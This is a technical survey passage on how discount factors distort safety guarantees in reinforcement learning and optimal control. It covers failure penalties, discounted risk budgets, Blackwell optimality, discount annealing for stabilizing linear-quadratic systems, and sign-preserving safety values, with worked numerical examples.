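With L = 1, the N-step example reaches the upper bound and has the same value as under the 2019 equation. In general, the 2018 value also depends on L, which designers usually set to the largest margin in the region they compute. If the road is 50 metres long, the doomed car at 24 metres has a 2018 value of +9.1 at γ = 0.99, compared with +1.09 under the 2019 equation. With the same car and wall on a 100-metre road, the 2018 value rises to +16.4.

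For a doomed state V is negative, so the upper bound implies that Z is below L(1 − γ^τ). If T is an upper limit on τ for all doomed states, then every state with Z above

L (1 − γᵀ)

is truly safe. The two thresholds enclose the boundary of the safe set from both sides. Zero lets in every safe state and some doomed ones, while the corrected threshold keeps out every doomed state and some safe ones.

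The corrected threshold is reliable only if any failure would come within the limit T, because a state that fails later can still pass. If nobody knows a limit, the only cautious choice is to let T grow without end, and the threshold then approaches L, which no state can exceed. T also has to cover the time to failure under the policy that the discounted objective prefers, and that policy may postpone the failure. In the example with failures after 10 and 500 steps, a limit of 10 would put the threshold at 0.10, and the state would pass with its value of 0.98.

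For the car, T is known. At 20 metres per second it stops within 25 steps, so on the 50-metre road with γ = 0.99 the threshold is 11.1. The doomed car has a value of 9.1 and correctly fails the test. But a car parked 11 metres from the wall wrongly fails too, because its value is 11. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the threshold to 1.2. For the drone, T is 12,000 steps, and even at γ = 0.999 the threshold is so close to L that almost no state passes.

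Akametalu and colleagues tested the bounds on the same accelerating object they used to test convergence, for which the exact safe set is known. They used discount rates of λ = 0.1 and 0.2 per unit of time, where γ = exp(−λΔt) for a time step Δt. They also set a limit of 2 time units on the time to the worst moment, which is reasonable because the object needs 1.5 time units to stop from the highest permitted speed. The corrected thresholds are 18% and 33% of L. At both discount rates, one contour of the discounted value ran outside the exact safe set and the other inside it, and the gap was narrower at the lower rate.

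In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) independently checked the 2018 equation on a pendulum balanced upright under random disturbances. The controller had to keep the angle within 0.3 radians and the angular velocity within 0.6 radians per second. Using a method without a discount, they computed the states from which it can do so forever with probability 1, and compared them with the states that the 2018 equation accepts at the zero threshold. At discount rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per second, the accepted set extended slightly beyond the true one, and at 0.3 it extended further. With their time step of 0.1 seconds, these rates correspond to discount factors (γ) of about 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The match was closest at γ = 1, where convergence is no longer guaranteed.

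The correct threshold therefore varies from state to state, depending on the time until the worst moment. Akametalu and colleagues acknowledge that no single contour of their discounted value marks the boundary exactly, and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism of some later discounted methods.

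## What do discounted penalties and cost budgets allow?

Designers of agents that maximize a discounted sum of rewards usually handle safety by adding a failure penalty to the rewards or by setting a budget for how much failure a policy may cause. In both cases, discounting gives a distant failure less weight, so the agent can accept one in exchange for a small immediate gain.

### The price of a distant failure

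Suppose an action gains the agent b now but causes a failure N steps later, with a penalty of C. Compared with doing nothing, the action scores b − γᴺC, so the agent takes it whenever b > γᴺC. To prevent this, the penalty must be at least b/γᴺ. The table lists this minimum as a multiple of the gain.

| Steps until failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (the car) | 1.3 | 1.03 | 1.003 |
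| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 12,000 (the drone) | 2 × 10⁵² | 164,000 | 3.3 |

Almost any sensible penalty is large enough for the car, which stops or crashes within 25 steps. No usable penalty is large enough for the drone at γ = 0.99. A penalty a million times the gain outweighs it only if the failure is at most 1,374 steps ahead, or a little over two minutes at ten steps a second. Making the penalty another thousand times larger adds only 687 steps.

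The penalty must be larger if the gain arrives at every step until the failure. At γ = 0.99, a long stream of gains is worth almost 100b, so the penalty for a failure 1,000 steps away has to exceed 2.3 million times b.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Thomas and colleagues proved that a finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe under certain conditions. The world must be deterministic, every reward must lie between r_min and r_max, and every doomed state must lead to failure within H steps whatever the agent does. After a failure, the agent receives −C at every step forever. The proof compares two actions available in a safe state:

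- An action that leads to a doomed state earns at most r_max for H steps and −C at every step after that. The discounted total is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1−γ).
- After an action that stays in the safe set, the agent can remain there forever, which earns at least r_min/(1−γ).

The safe action scores higher if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, C must exceed about 23,000 per step. A penalty of 23,000 at every step equals a single penalty of 2.3 million, which matches the figure for a stream of gains. The penalty has to be this large only because of the discount. As γ approaches 1, the condition shrinks to C > −r_min, so the reward at each step after failure only has to be lower than the worst safe reward.

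The condition requires knowing H, or at least an upper limit on it. Thomas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and assumed H = 10 in their experiments with simulated walking robots, so the factor 1/γᴴ was only 1.11. If a robot can be doomed for more than ten steps, the proof no longer applies. Their method had far fewer violations than the other methods tested but still had some, which is unsurprising because it also had to learn how the robots move.

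In the result for deterministic systems mentioned earlier, Massiani and colleagues apply a finite penalty once, at the moment of failure. Their proof also needs an upper limit, T_f, on the time between failure becoming unavoidable and failure happening. With a penalty above their threshold, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further doesn't make the exact solution worse. The threshold contains the factor (1/γ)^T_f, so it grows exponentially with T_f, as the table shows.

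They illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf. It takes the robot 5 units of time to drive from the ledge to a resting place at the far end, and it pays 1 per unit of time on the way. If it drives off the ledge instead, it earns 1 per unit of time while it falls, and after one unit it hits the ground and breaks. The weight of future rewards falls by a factor of e every τ units of time, so τ acts as the effective horizon. Their formula for the smallest sufficient penalty gives these values:

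| Effective horizon τ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | no discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient penalty | 4,405 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 6 |

With a short horizon, the penalty must be large enough to offset the discounting during the fall. With a long horizon, the required penalty rises slightly again, because the robot counts the whole loss from the drive and so has more reason to jump. A longer horizon therefore does not always reduce the penalty a designer needs. Without discounting, the drive loses 5 and the fall earns 1, so the penalty must exceed 6.

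The penalty needed depends on the task rewards as well as the discount. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was for reaching the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When the satellite also earned rewards for being near the right distance at any speed, some states from which failure was unavoidable gave high rewards, and the penalty had to be 111 times the reward.

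If there are no task rewards, any penalty works at any discount factor. A doomed state then has a value of −C times some power of γ, which is negative, and a safe state has a value of exactly zero. The worst-moment value, by contrast, can turn positive for a doomed state. But doomed and safe states can be hard to tell apart numerically. With a penalty of 1, some of the satellite's doomed states had values as close to zero as −0.0054. For the drone with γ = 0.99, the value would be about −4 × 10⁻⁵³, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

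Massiani and colleagues conclude from the exponential factor that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalize the earlier one. For the drone, that means applying the penalty when it flies out of reach of its last landing site, which removes the delay from the formula. But the designer then has to know where the safe set ends, and finding that boundary was the original problem.

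A very large penalty has drawbacks too. Massiani and colleagues warn that it can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and in experiments by Thomas and colleagues, a larger penalty C reduced violations but slowed learning. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that raising γ towards 1 instead sharply increases the variance of the updates.

Chance weakens the case for penalties further, because even a careful action may end in failure. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action counts as acceptable if some policy keeps its risk of ever failing below p. Any other action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their argument allows for the worst case, in which the careful action fails at once and pays the full penalty while the reckless one pays it H steps later. It gives a finite C only if

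qγᴴ > p

They also remark that q cannot exceed p, in which case no γ below 1 could meet the condition. But q can exceed p if no action has a risk between the two. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, for example, the condition holds at γ = 0.99 for delays of up to 218 steps. For longer delays, this argument doesn't show that any penalty is large enough.

### What a discounted budget permits

A *constrained decision process* keeps the cost of failure separate from the reward. The agent maximizes its expected discounted reward while keeping its expected discounted cost within a budget. As *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* describes, the usual solution multiplies the cost above the budget by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. The algorithm raises λ while the policy is over budget and lowers it otherwise, so in effect it tunes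 the penalty itself. This method controls only the average cost over many runs.

Suppose the cost is 1 at the moment of failure and 0 otherwise, and let T be the step at which the agent fails, with T infinite if it never does. The discounted cost of a run is then γ to the power T, and the budget requires

E[γᵀ] ≤ δ

where E denotes the average over runs. Without the discount, the same budget would cap the probability of ever failing at δ. With it, the guarantee depends on how far ahead one looks. Every run that fails by step H contributes at least γᴴ to the average, so the probability of failing by then satisfies γᴴ P(T ≤ H) ≤ δ, or

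P(T ≤ H) ≤ δγ⁻ᴴ

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Steps H | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 459 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted probability of failure by step H | 1% | 2.7% | 7.5% | 20% | 56% | 100% |

Policies can reach these limits. One that fails at step 300 with a probability of 20% and otherwise never fails uses the whole budget. One that is certain to fail at step 459 has a discounted cost of 0.0099, which is also within the budget. At ten steps a second, an agent can therefore fail every time and still meet a nominal risk budget of 1%, provided it lasts 46 seconds.

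Failures can also come at random times. Suppose the agent has a constant *hazard rate*, the probability of failing in the next step given no failure so far. The same budget permits a hazard rate of about 1 in 9,800. At that rate, the agent runs for 16 minutes on average before failing and has a 97.5% chance of failing within an hour.

A designer who knows how long the agent will run can tighten the budget to match. Keeping the risk over 1,000 steps below 1% at γ = 0.99 requires a δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Guarding against late failures this way makes the budget extremely strict about early ones, allowing a failure in the first few steps less than once in two million runs.

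The discount horizons people use for safety can be much shorter than these. Thomas and colleagues compared their method with several that train a separate estimate of discounted risk and share a threshold for acceptable risk. After tuning, the discount factors for risk were 0.5 or 0.6 and the thresholds were between 0.2 and 0.4. With these settings, a method with an exact estimate would allow an action that is certain to cause failure two to four steps later.

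A budget of zero avoids the problem, because γ to the power T is positive for any finite T. Massiani and colleagues use this fact to show that a policy of zero discounted risk is safe in a deterministic system. Their theorem on finite penalties applies to this case but not to budgets above zero. In their counterexample, an agent can stay safe for no reward or gamble for a reward of 1 and then fail, and the budget allows it to gamble with a probability of 0.1. The best policy always gambles if the penalty is below 10 and never gambles if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of gambling scores the same, so the optimization doesn't single out 0.1. Some constrained problems therefore need a policy that randomizes between actions, and a fixed penalty cannot determine the right probabilities.

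### How close to 1 is close enough?

Discounting can lead to the wrong plan even when nothing can fail. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with positions 0 to 5 on a line. The agent starts at 0 and wants to reach 5, where it can stop at no further cost. A move from position x costs x + 1, so the trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. If the agent keeps pushing left at position 0, it stays there and incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever.

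Without discounting, staying put has infinite cost, so the trip is better. With discounting, staying put costs 1/(1−γ), and the trip costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴. At γ = 0.9 the costs are 10 and 11.4, so the best discounted plan is never to set out. The trip becomes the better plan only when γ exceeds about 0.916, which gives an effective horizon of about 12 steps, although the trip takes only five. Georgiev and colleagues prove that in any problem where the agent can either reach the goal or go round in a loop, there are costs and a discount factor for which the best discounted plan never reaches the goal.

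In this example, every γ above 0.916 gives the right plan. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is the best discounted policy for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. This is because the discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either identical or equal at only finitely many discount factors. Since there are finitely many policies, their ranking changes only finitely many times as γ increases, and it stays the same after the last change.

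*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the *Blackwell discount factor* as the point above which every optimal discounted policy is also Blackwell optimal. For an action that brings a gain of b now and a larger penalty of C after N steps, it is (b/C) to the power 1/N. If the penalty is ten times the gain, this is 0.9977 for a delay of 1,000 steps and 0.9998 for the drone's 12,000. The factor can also be close to 1 because the penalty is only slightly larger than the gain. If the penalty is 1% larger and comes after 1,000 steps, the agent needs an effective horizon of about 100,000 steps.

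A designer cannot find the Blackwell discount factor just by raising γ until the policy stops changing, because the policy may change again at a higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the better of two policies can switch any number of times as γ rises, at any chosen values of γ. In their smallest example, one action gives an immediate reward of 1, and another gives rewards of 0, 6 and −8 over three steps. The first action is better when γ is below 1/4 or above 1/2, and the second is better in between.

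Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive a value of γ that is always high enough, using a lower bound on the distance between two roots of a polynomial. This value depends only on the number of states, the largest reward, and the precision of the rewards and probabilities, but it is extremely conservative. For three states, deterministic moves and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, 1−γ must be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The effective horizon is then more than 10¹⁶ steps, or about 75 million years at ten steps a second, and ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds such a γ to 1. The true Blackwell discount factor may be far lower, but this is the only general guarantee they offer. Exact solvers can still use it to find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, because the number of digits in γ grows only moderately with the size of the problem. That result does not extend to methods that learn from samples, since their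 learning time can grow with the effective horizon.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems with less written reasoning. They used a discount factor close to 1 to reduce the reward for a correct answer according to the length of the reasoning. They prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible success rate and, among the policies that achieve it, the shortest successful solutions. Too low a discount factor can favour a quick policy that fails more often. In one example, a two-step shortcut that succeeds 90% of the time has a higher discounted return than a policy that always succeeds in three or four steps with equal probability, unless γ is above 0.93. In their experiments, discounting shortened the answers substantially at the same accuracy. These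 tasks have a fixed maximum length, which makes a suitable γ much easier to find than in a task that never ends.

Blackwell optimality also cannot correct a penalty that is too small. If C is less than b, the agent takes the gain and fails at every discount factor, however close to 1.

### Average cost and the single fatal failure

Minimizing the average cost per step over an endless run avoids the choice of γ. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes Blackwell optimality as the link between the two approaches, because a Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best possible average. However, a policy with the best possible average is not necessarily Blackwell-optimal.

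Suppose an agent crashes at step 10, receives a penalty of 1,000, and receives no penalties afterwards. After n steps its average penalty is 1,000/n, which approaches zero as n grows. Its long-run average is therefore the same as that of an agent that never crashes. As Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, this average ignores everything that happens within a finite time, and a fatal failure happens only once. More generally, if every run ends in a final state with no further reward, all policies have an average reward of zero and the criterion cannot rank them (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*).

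They also point out that a discount factor extremely close to 1 can bring the same problem back. In finite-precision arithmetic, the result can become indistinguishable from the average, so early rewards no longer break ties. They therefore recommend a γ above the Blackwell discount factor but not too close to 1.

Penalizing the agent at every step after a fatal failure, as Thomas and colleagues do, makes the failure count toward the long-run average cost. If the penalty is 1 per step and there are no other costs, that average is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that never fails. The expected average is then the probability of ever failing, without discounting.

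If the agent instead starts again after each run, the average is a cost per step, and it can favour a low-cost loop just as a discounted sum can. Georgiev and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent receives a bonus at the goal and then returns to the start. In the six-position example, the trip and the return take six steps and cost 15, an average of 2.5 per step, whereas staying at position 0 costs 1 per step. The agent sets out only if the bonus is larger than 9. In other problems, too large a bonus can make the agent prefer a shorter but higher-cost route, because it then collects the bonus more often.

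Averages are also harder to learn. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, the Bellman operator for the average is not a contraction and may have several solutions, a difficulty that discounting removes. They add that a slight change in the policy can make the average jump. For example, if the agent is charged 1 at every step after failure, the average cost is 0 when the hazard rate is zero, but 1 when the hazard rate is constant at one in a billion, because the agent is then certain to fail eventually.

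## Does raising the discount factor towards one restore the guarantee?

The errors that discounting causes shrink as γ approaches 1, so an obvious repair is to raise γ during training, which is called *discount annealing*. Under mild conditions, this corrects the value of every state in the limit. But training usually stops at some γ below 1, where a state from which failure is inevitable still looks safe if the failure comes late enough. Linear systems with quadratic costs are an exception, because annealing can provably reach γ = 1 for them.

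### Raising γ in stages

An annealed run starts with a low γ, at which the contraction is strong and the random initial values soon lose their influence. The algorithm trains for a while, raises γ, and carries on from the values or policy it has learned so far. Hsu and colleagues used this schedule in some of their experiments:

γ = min { 1 − 0.2 × 0.5ᵏ, 0.999999 }

Here k is the number of completed twentieths of the run. Training starts at γ = 0.8, an effective horizon of five steps. The horizon then doubles after every 5% of the run, until γ reaches its cap at the 90% mark with a horizon of a million steps. They report that starting at 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and that the network then could not learn the value function well. (They did train one two-dimensional problem at a fixed 0.9999.)

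Doubling the horizon keeps each correction moderate. If the margin is 1 for N steps and −m afterwards, one doubling moves the discounted value by at most about a quarter of the distance between 1 and −m, whatever N is. However, the late stages are so short that they can refine the values learned earlier but can hardly correct large errors in them. In a run of 5 million updates, a length Hsu and colleagues used, each stage has 250,000, while at γ = 0.999999 an error in the value can take 4.6 million rounds to shrink by 99%. This probably mattered little in their tasks, which were short. They tested the policies for a two-car pursuit game over 100 steps.

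Other schedules stop much earlier. For example, the one Chen and colleagues used for their baseline ended at 0.99. Schedules stop below 1 because the false solutions return at γ = 1.

### What the limit theorems promise

Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted reach-avoid value of a state approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. The same holds for the pure safety value. If the agent has finitely many actions, this is because every doomed state has a deadline, a step by which the agent has failed under any policy. Without a deadline, the agent could survive for any number of steps, and by always choosing an action that keeps arbitrarily long survival possible, it would survive forever, so the state would not be doomed.

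Suppose that from a doomed state, every policy reaches a margin of −m or lower within N steps, and that the margin never exceeds M. The discounted safety value is then at most M − (M+m)γᴺ, which is negative once γᴺ exceeds M/(M+m). So for each doomed state, some γ below 1 is high enough to make the value negative.

This argument finds a γ for a given state, but a training run has to classify every state with one γ fixed in advance. If deadlines have no upper limit, some doomed states can still look safe at any γ below 1. The table shows what it takes to recognize a failure as deep as the margin before it (m = 1). The last column gives the smallest persistent downward error per update that can make a safe state with a safety value of 1 look doomed.

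| Steps until failure | γ must exceed | Effective horizon | Rounds that cut an initial error to 1% | Harmful error per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9931 | 145 | 660 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 1,443 | 6,600 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 0.99993 | 14,427 | 66,000 | 0.00007 |

Every column after the first depends on 1−γ alone. This quantity sets both the size of the bias and the strength of the contraction, so reducing the bias weakens the contraction. A failure ten times as far away needs a horizon ten times as long, so learning can take up to ten times as many rounds and updates must be ten times as accurate. Shallow failures need an even longer horizon. If the failure 10,000 steps away has a depth of only 0.1, γ must exceed 0.99999.

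How much annealing helps in practice depends on how many doomed states fail late. Consider the system x' = 1.1x + u, where x is the state, x' is the next state and u is a control between −1 and 1. The system fails when x leaves the range from −20 to 20. The control can hold the state at any value from −10 to 10. Just outside that range, the state drifts away slowly at first, so failure can come arbitrarily late. But the drift grows by 10% a step, so only a thin band of states fails late. With the distance to failure as the margin, the doomed states that look safe at γ = 0.99 all lie within 0.04 of the boundary at ±10. At γ = 0.999, they lie within 10⁻²⁷ of it.

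The drone with no landing site in reach is different, because its battery drains at a constant rate. With the same margins as before and a full battery of 12,000 steps, 99% of its doomed battery levels look safe at γ = 0.99. Raising γ to 0.999 reduces this only to 94%, and raising it to 0.9999 reduces it to 42%. At 0.99995 none of them look safe, but the error would return for a drone with a larger battery.

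These figures assume an exact solution. Hsu and colleagues' networks all ended training with γ at 0.9999 or higher and still produced false successes. The exact reach-avoid value produces none, so these errors came from the learning, and a higher γ would not have removed them.

### A problem in which annealing works

In a *linear-quadratic* problem, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control, and the cost of each step is quadratic in both. The aim is usually *stability*, which means that the state returns to an equilibrium and stays there. In the earlier example, x' = 1.1x + u, the state grows by 10% a step without control. This time u has no limit but is heavily penalized, with each step costing x² + 1000u².

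Discounting has an exact meaning here, which Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, derive in a few lines. Multiply the state and control at step t by γ to the power t/2. The discounted cost of the original system then equals the undiscounted cost of the rescaled one, and the rescaled system follows

x' = √γ (1.1x + u)

A discounted controller is therefore the best controller for a damped system, in which every step shrinks the state by an extra factor of √γ. It only has to stabilize that system, so it can leave the real system, which lacks this damping, unstable.

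When γ is below 1/1.1², or about 0.83, discounting alone outweighs the growth, so doing nothing has a finite discounted cost. At γ = 0.5, that cost is only 0.2% above the optimum. The optimal controller barely acts, and the state grows about 12,000-fold in 100 steps. When γ is between 0.83 and 0.90, doing nothing has an infinite discounted cost, so the optimal controller does act, but too weakly to stop the growth.

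For x' = ax + u with a above 1 and a cost of x² + ru², solving for the optimal controller shows that it stabilizes the real system only if

γ > (a−1)r / (1 + a(a−1)r)

This gives 0.901 for the example. For a = 2 and r = 1 it gives 1/3, which matches an example in the 2017 notes *discounted infinite horizon lqr*.

Annealing gets past the threshold because each stage's controller still works at a somewhat higher γ. If the real state grows by a factor c per step, the discounted cost stays finite as long as γ is below 1/c². The next stage can use any such γ and start from the current controller:

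| γ in this stage | Growth factor c under the best controller | Limit on the next γ |
|---|---|---|
| none yet (u = 0) | 1.100 | 0.826 |
| 0.8 | 1.082 | 0.854 |
| 0.85 | 1.050 | 0.907 |
| 0.9 | 1.001 | 0.998 |
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 1 allowed |
| 1 | 0.905 | |

An algorithm that doesn't know c can calculate the limit from costs. In this one-dimensional example, it can multiply γ by any factor below 1 + ℓ/(J−ℓ), where J is the controller's total discounted cost and ℓ is the part from the first step. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) proves a rule of the same form for controllers that observe only part of the state.

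The general proof is due to Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*. Their algorithm needs a simulator but no model of the system, and no stabilizing controller to begin with:

1. Start with the controller that does nothing and a γ low enough for its cost to be finite.
2. Improve the controller by gradient descent until its discounted cost is close to the minimum.
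3. Search for a higher γ at which this controller costs between 2.5 and 8 times as much as before.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new γ. When γ reaches 1, improve the controller one last time and stop.

They prove that the result is stable and nearly optimal for the undiscounted problem, and that the number of stages has a finite upper bound. In one dimension the bound is 64P⁴ log(1/γ₀), where P is the optimal undiscounted cost from x = 1 and γ₀ is the starting discount factor. The bound is very loose. In the example P is about 216, so starting from 0.8 the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁰ stages, while the table shows only five.

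The stages are necessary because, as Perdomo and colleagues prove, no choice of cost weights makes a single, heavily discounted problem reliable. For a particular two-dimensional system and any γ low enough to start from, they find a way to attach the control so that the system is controllable but the optimal discounted controller leaves it unstable.

*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) extends discount annealing to find one controller that stabilizes many sampled systems at once. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) applies the method only to the unstable part of the system, which reduces the dimension of the problem.

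For smooth nonlinear systems, Perdomo and colleagues prove stability only near the equilibrium. Discounting and damping are no longer equivalent in these systems, so the simulator has to apply the damping itself, which a physical robot cannot do. They tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. When training started at a radius of 0.7 or less around the upright equilibrium, all 20 runs reached γ = 1 within nine stages. At a radius of about 0.75, some damped runs diverged and the gradient became undefined. The controllers trained at a radius of 0.7 recovered from any starting state within a radius of about 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the optimal controller of the linearized system.

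### Stability under a discounted cost

If γ has to stay below 1, one can ask how high it must be for the optimal controller to be stable. Gaitsgory and colleagues give a condition that also covers nonlinear systems. It requires a cost that is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, and a constant C such that the total discounted cost from any state is at most C times the lowest possible cost of the present step. The equilibrium is stable if

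C < 1/(1−γ)

The right-hand side is the effective horizon. The proof shows that the total remaining cost then falls by at least a fixed percentage at every step, which forces the state towards the equilibrium.

The condition is sufficient but often much stricter than necessary. In the example x' = 1.1x + u, it requires γ above about 0.995, although 0.901 is enough. In a two-dimensional example from Gaitsgory and colleagues, it requires 0.846, while the true threshold is about 0.31.

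*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general result for nonlinear systems. It assumes that the controller can bring the state back to the goal at a bounded cost, and that a state away from the goal can be detected from the cost. For a chosen region of starting states and a chosen neighbourhood of the goal, the optimal controller then brings every state in the region into the neighbourhood if γ is close enough to 1. Exact convergence needs stronger assumptions. As with the limit theorems for safety values, the required γ depends on the region and the precision, and may be higher for a larger region or a smaller neighbourhood.

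The guarantee becomes weaker with random disturbances. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves *recurrence*, which means that the state keeps returning to a region but may leave it in between. An agent that must never fail could fail during a single departure from that region.

Raising γ can even destabilize a system over some range. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give a two-dimensional linear system that is stable without control. Under the optimal controller, it is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. A designer therefore cannot assume that each stage of annealing is at least as stable as the one before. They also show how to keep γ fixed and impose stability as a separate requirement. In their example,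 the cost of one such controller was less than 0.1% above the discounted optimum at every γ.

A lower γ can help when the model of the system is wrong. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) derives a stability condition that limits the combined effect of the discount and the model error. The discount contributes B(1−γ), where B bounds the undiscounted cost as C does above. But discounting also reduces how much model errors accumulate, and in one of the paper's examples the controller tolerated a larger model error with a discount than without.

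### What general safety problems lack

In an unstable linear system, the state grows from the start, and the cost grows with it by a factor of c² per step. Once γc² exceeds 1, the cost grows faster than the discount shrinks it, however distant the final disaster is. In the example, an effective horizon of little more than ten steps is therefore enough to find a controller that holds the state forever. The drone's margin, by contrast, stays at 1 until the battery is empty, so nothing grows to offset the discount.

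Linear-quadratic problems also provide a starting policy, because doing nothing has a finite cost at a low enough γ. The cost of each controller can then be used to determine how far to raise γ next. The end point, γ = 1, is usable because a stabilizing controller still has a finite cost there and gradient descent can improve it. In a safety problem, a learned value can't be used in a comparable way to determine whether γ is high enough, and at γ = 1 the equation has false solutions.

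Even a proof of stability does not rule out failure on the way to the equilibrium. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues allows the state to grow temporarily, to at most √(2P) times its initial size in one dimension. For the example this factor is about 21, so the theorem alone guarantees that the state stays within 20 only if it starts within about 1. (In fact, the final controller shrinks this state at every step.)

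A plain failure penalty does not meet the stability condition of Gaitsgory and colleagues for any γ below 1. In a doomed state, the present step has zero cost but the total cost to come is positive, so no constant C times the present cost can bound the total. A cost that rises as the drone's remaining range falls below the distance to the nearest landing site would be positive before the failure, but the designer would have to know the range and the distance.

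## Can the discount be kept without moving the boundary of the safe set?

The 2019 equation of Fisac and colleagues makes doomed states look safe because every update mixes in some of the present margin. Multiplying each future margin by a positive weight before taking the minimum avoids this, because a positive weight never changes a margin's sign. The boundary of the safe set then stays in place at any discount factor, and the update can still be a contraction. But the value of a distant failure shrinks towards zero, so small errors can hide the failure. Other methods avoid the shrinking, but they need long recordings, states already known to be safe, or much more computation.

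### Weights that keep the sign

The *sign-preserving value* of a state is

W(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ g(s_t)

If failure is unavoidable, every policy eventually meets a negative margin. With finitely many actions, all policies do so by a common deadline, so W is strictly negative. If some policy never fails, its weighted margins are all zero or positive, and they shrink towards zero because the weights do and the margins are bounded. Over an endless future, W is therefore exactly zero in every safe state.

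The matching update is

W(s) = min { g(s), γ max over actions of W(s') }

It is a contraction for the same reason as the 2019 update. Here are the three values for some familiar cases, with γ = 0.99:

| State | Safety value | Value under the 2019 equation | Sign-preserving value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s (doomed) | −1 | +1.09 | −0.78 |
| Car 26 m from the wall at 20 m/s (safe) | +1 | +3.09 | 0 |
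| Car parked 10 m from the wall (safe) | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Drone 12,000 steps before it falls (doomed) | −1 | +1.00 | −4 × 10⁻⁵³ |

The last column has the right sign in every row, but it no longer distinguishes a car with one metre to spare from a car with ten, so a controller that intervenes when the safety value gets low cannot use it. Discounting also still distorts the ranking of failures. Given the earlier choice between failures after 10 and 500 steps, the agent again prefers the later and deeper one, which scores −0.01 against −0.90.

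Positive weights entered this literature for a different purpose, which was to limit how fast the safety margin can shrink. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses weights that grow with the delay. In discrete steps, its value is the best achievable minimum of γ⁻ᵗ g(s_t) over a finite horizon, against worst-case disturbances. If that value is b, and b is above zero, the controller can keep the margin at step t at or above bγᵗ. The same idea underlies a *control barrier function*, a function of the state that the controller must not let fall faster than a rate proportional to its current value. The plain safety value is stricter, since its optimal controller would never let a parked car move closer to the wall.

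With growing weights, the update multiplies the next value by 1/γ, which is above 1, so the update is not a contraction. Choi and colleagues instead compute backwards from the end of the horizon. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* builds on their value but reverses the exponent, so that the weights shrink. It proves that the resulting update is a contraction whose only solution is the continuous-time value. However, over an infinite horizon the reversal makes the value of every safe state zero, so the value no longer shows how much room is left.

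Since so many states have a value of exactly zero, it matters whether a definition says "above zero" or "at least zero". Zero has to count as safe when the goal is to avoid failure. When the goal is to reach a target, and signs are set so that larger is better, it has to count as not reaching the target, because an agent that never arrives also has a value of zero. In one place, *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* includes the zeros in the set of states that can reach the target, which would admit every state over an infinite horizon. Its later proposition correctly uses the strict inequality. Choi and colleagues count zero as safe, and their horizon is finite, so safe states can have positive values anyway.

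Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) get the same sign from an ordinary discounted sum in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. The cost is negative inside the target and zero outside it, so the lowest achievable total is negative exactly where the system can reach the target, and zero everywhere else. They note that avoidance works analogously. If the set to reach or avoid is the failure set, the sum is the usual discounted failure penalty without any task reward. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore learn it without a special update.

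### What the correct sign costs in precision

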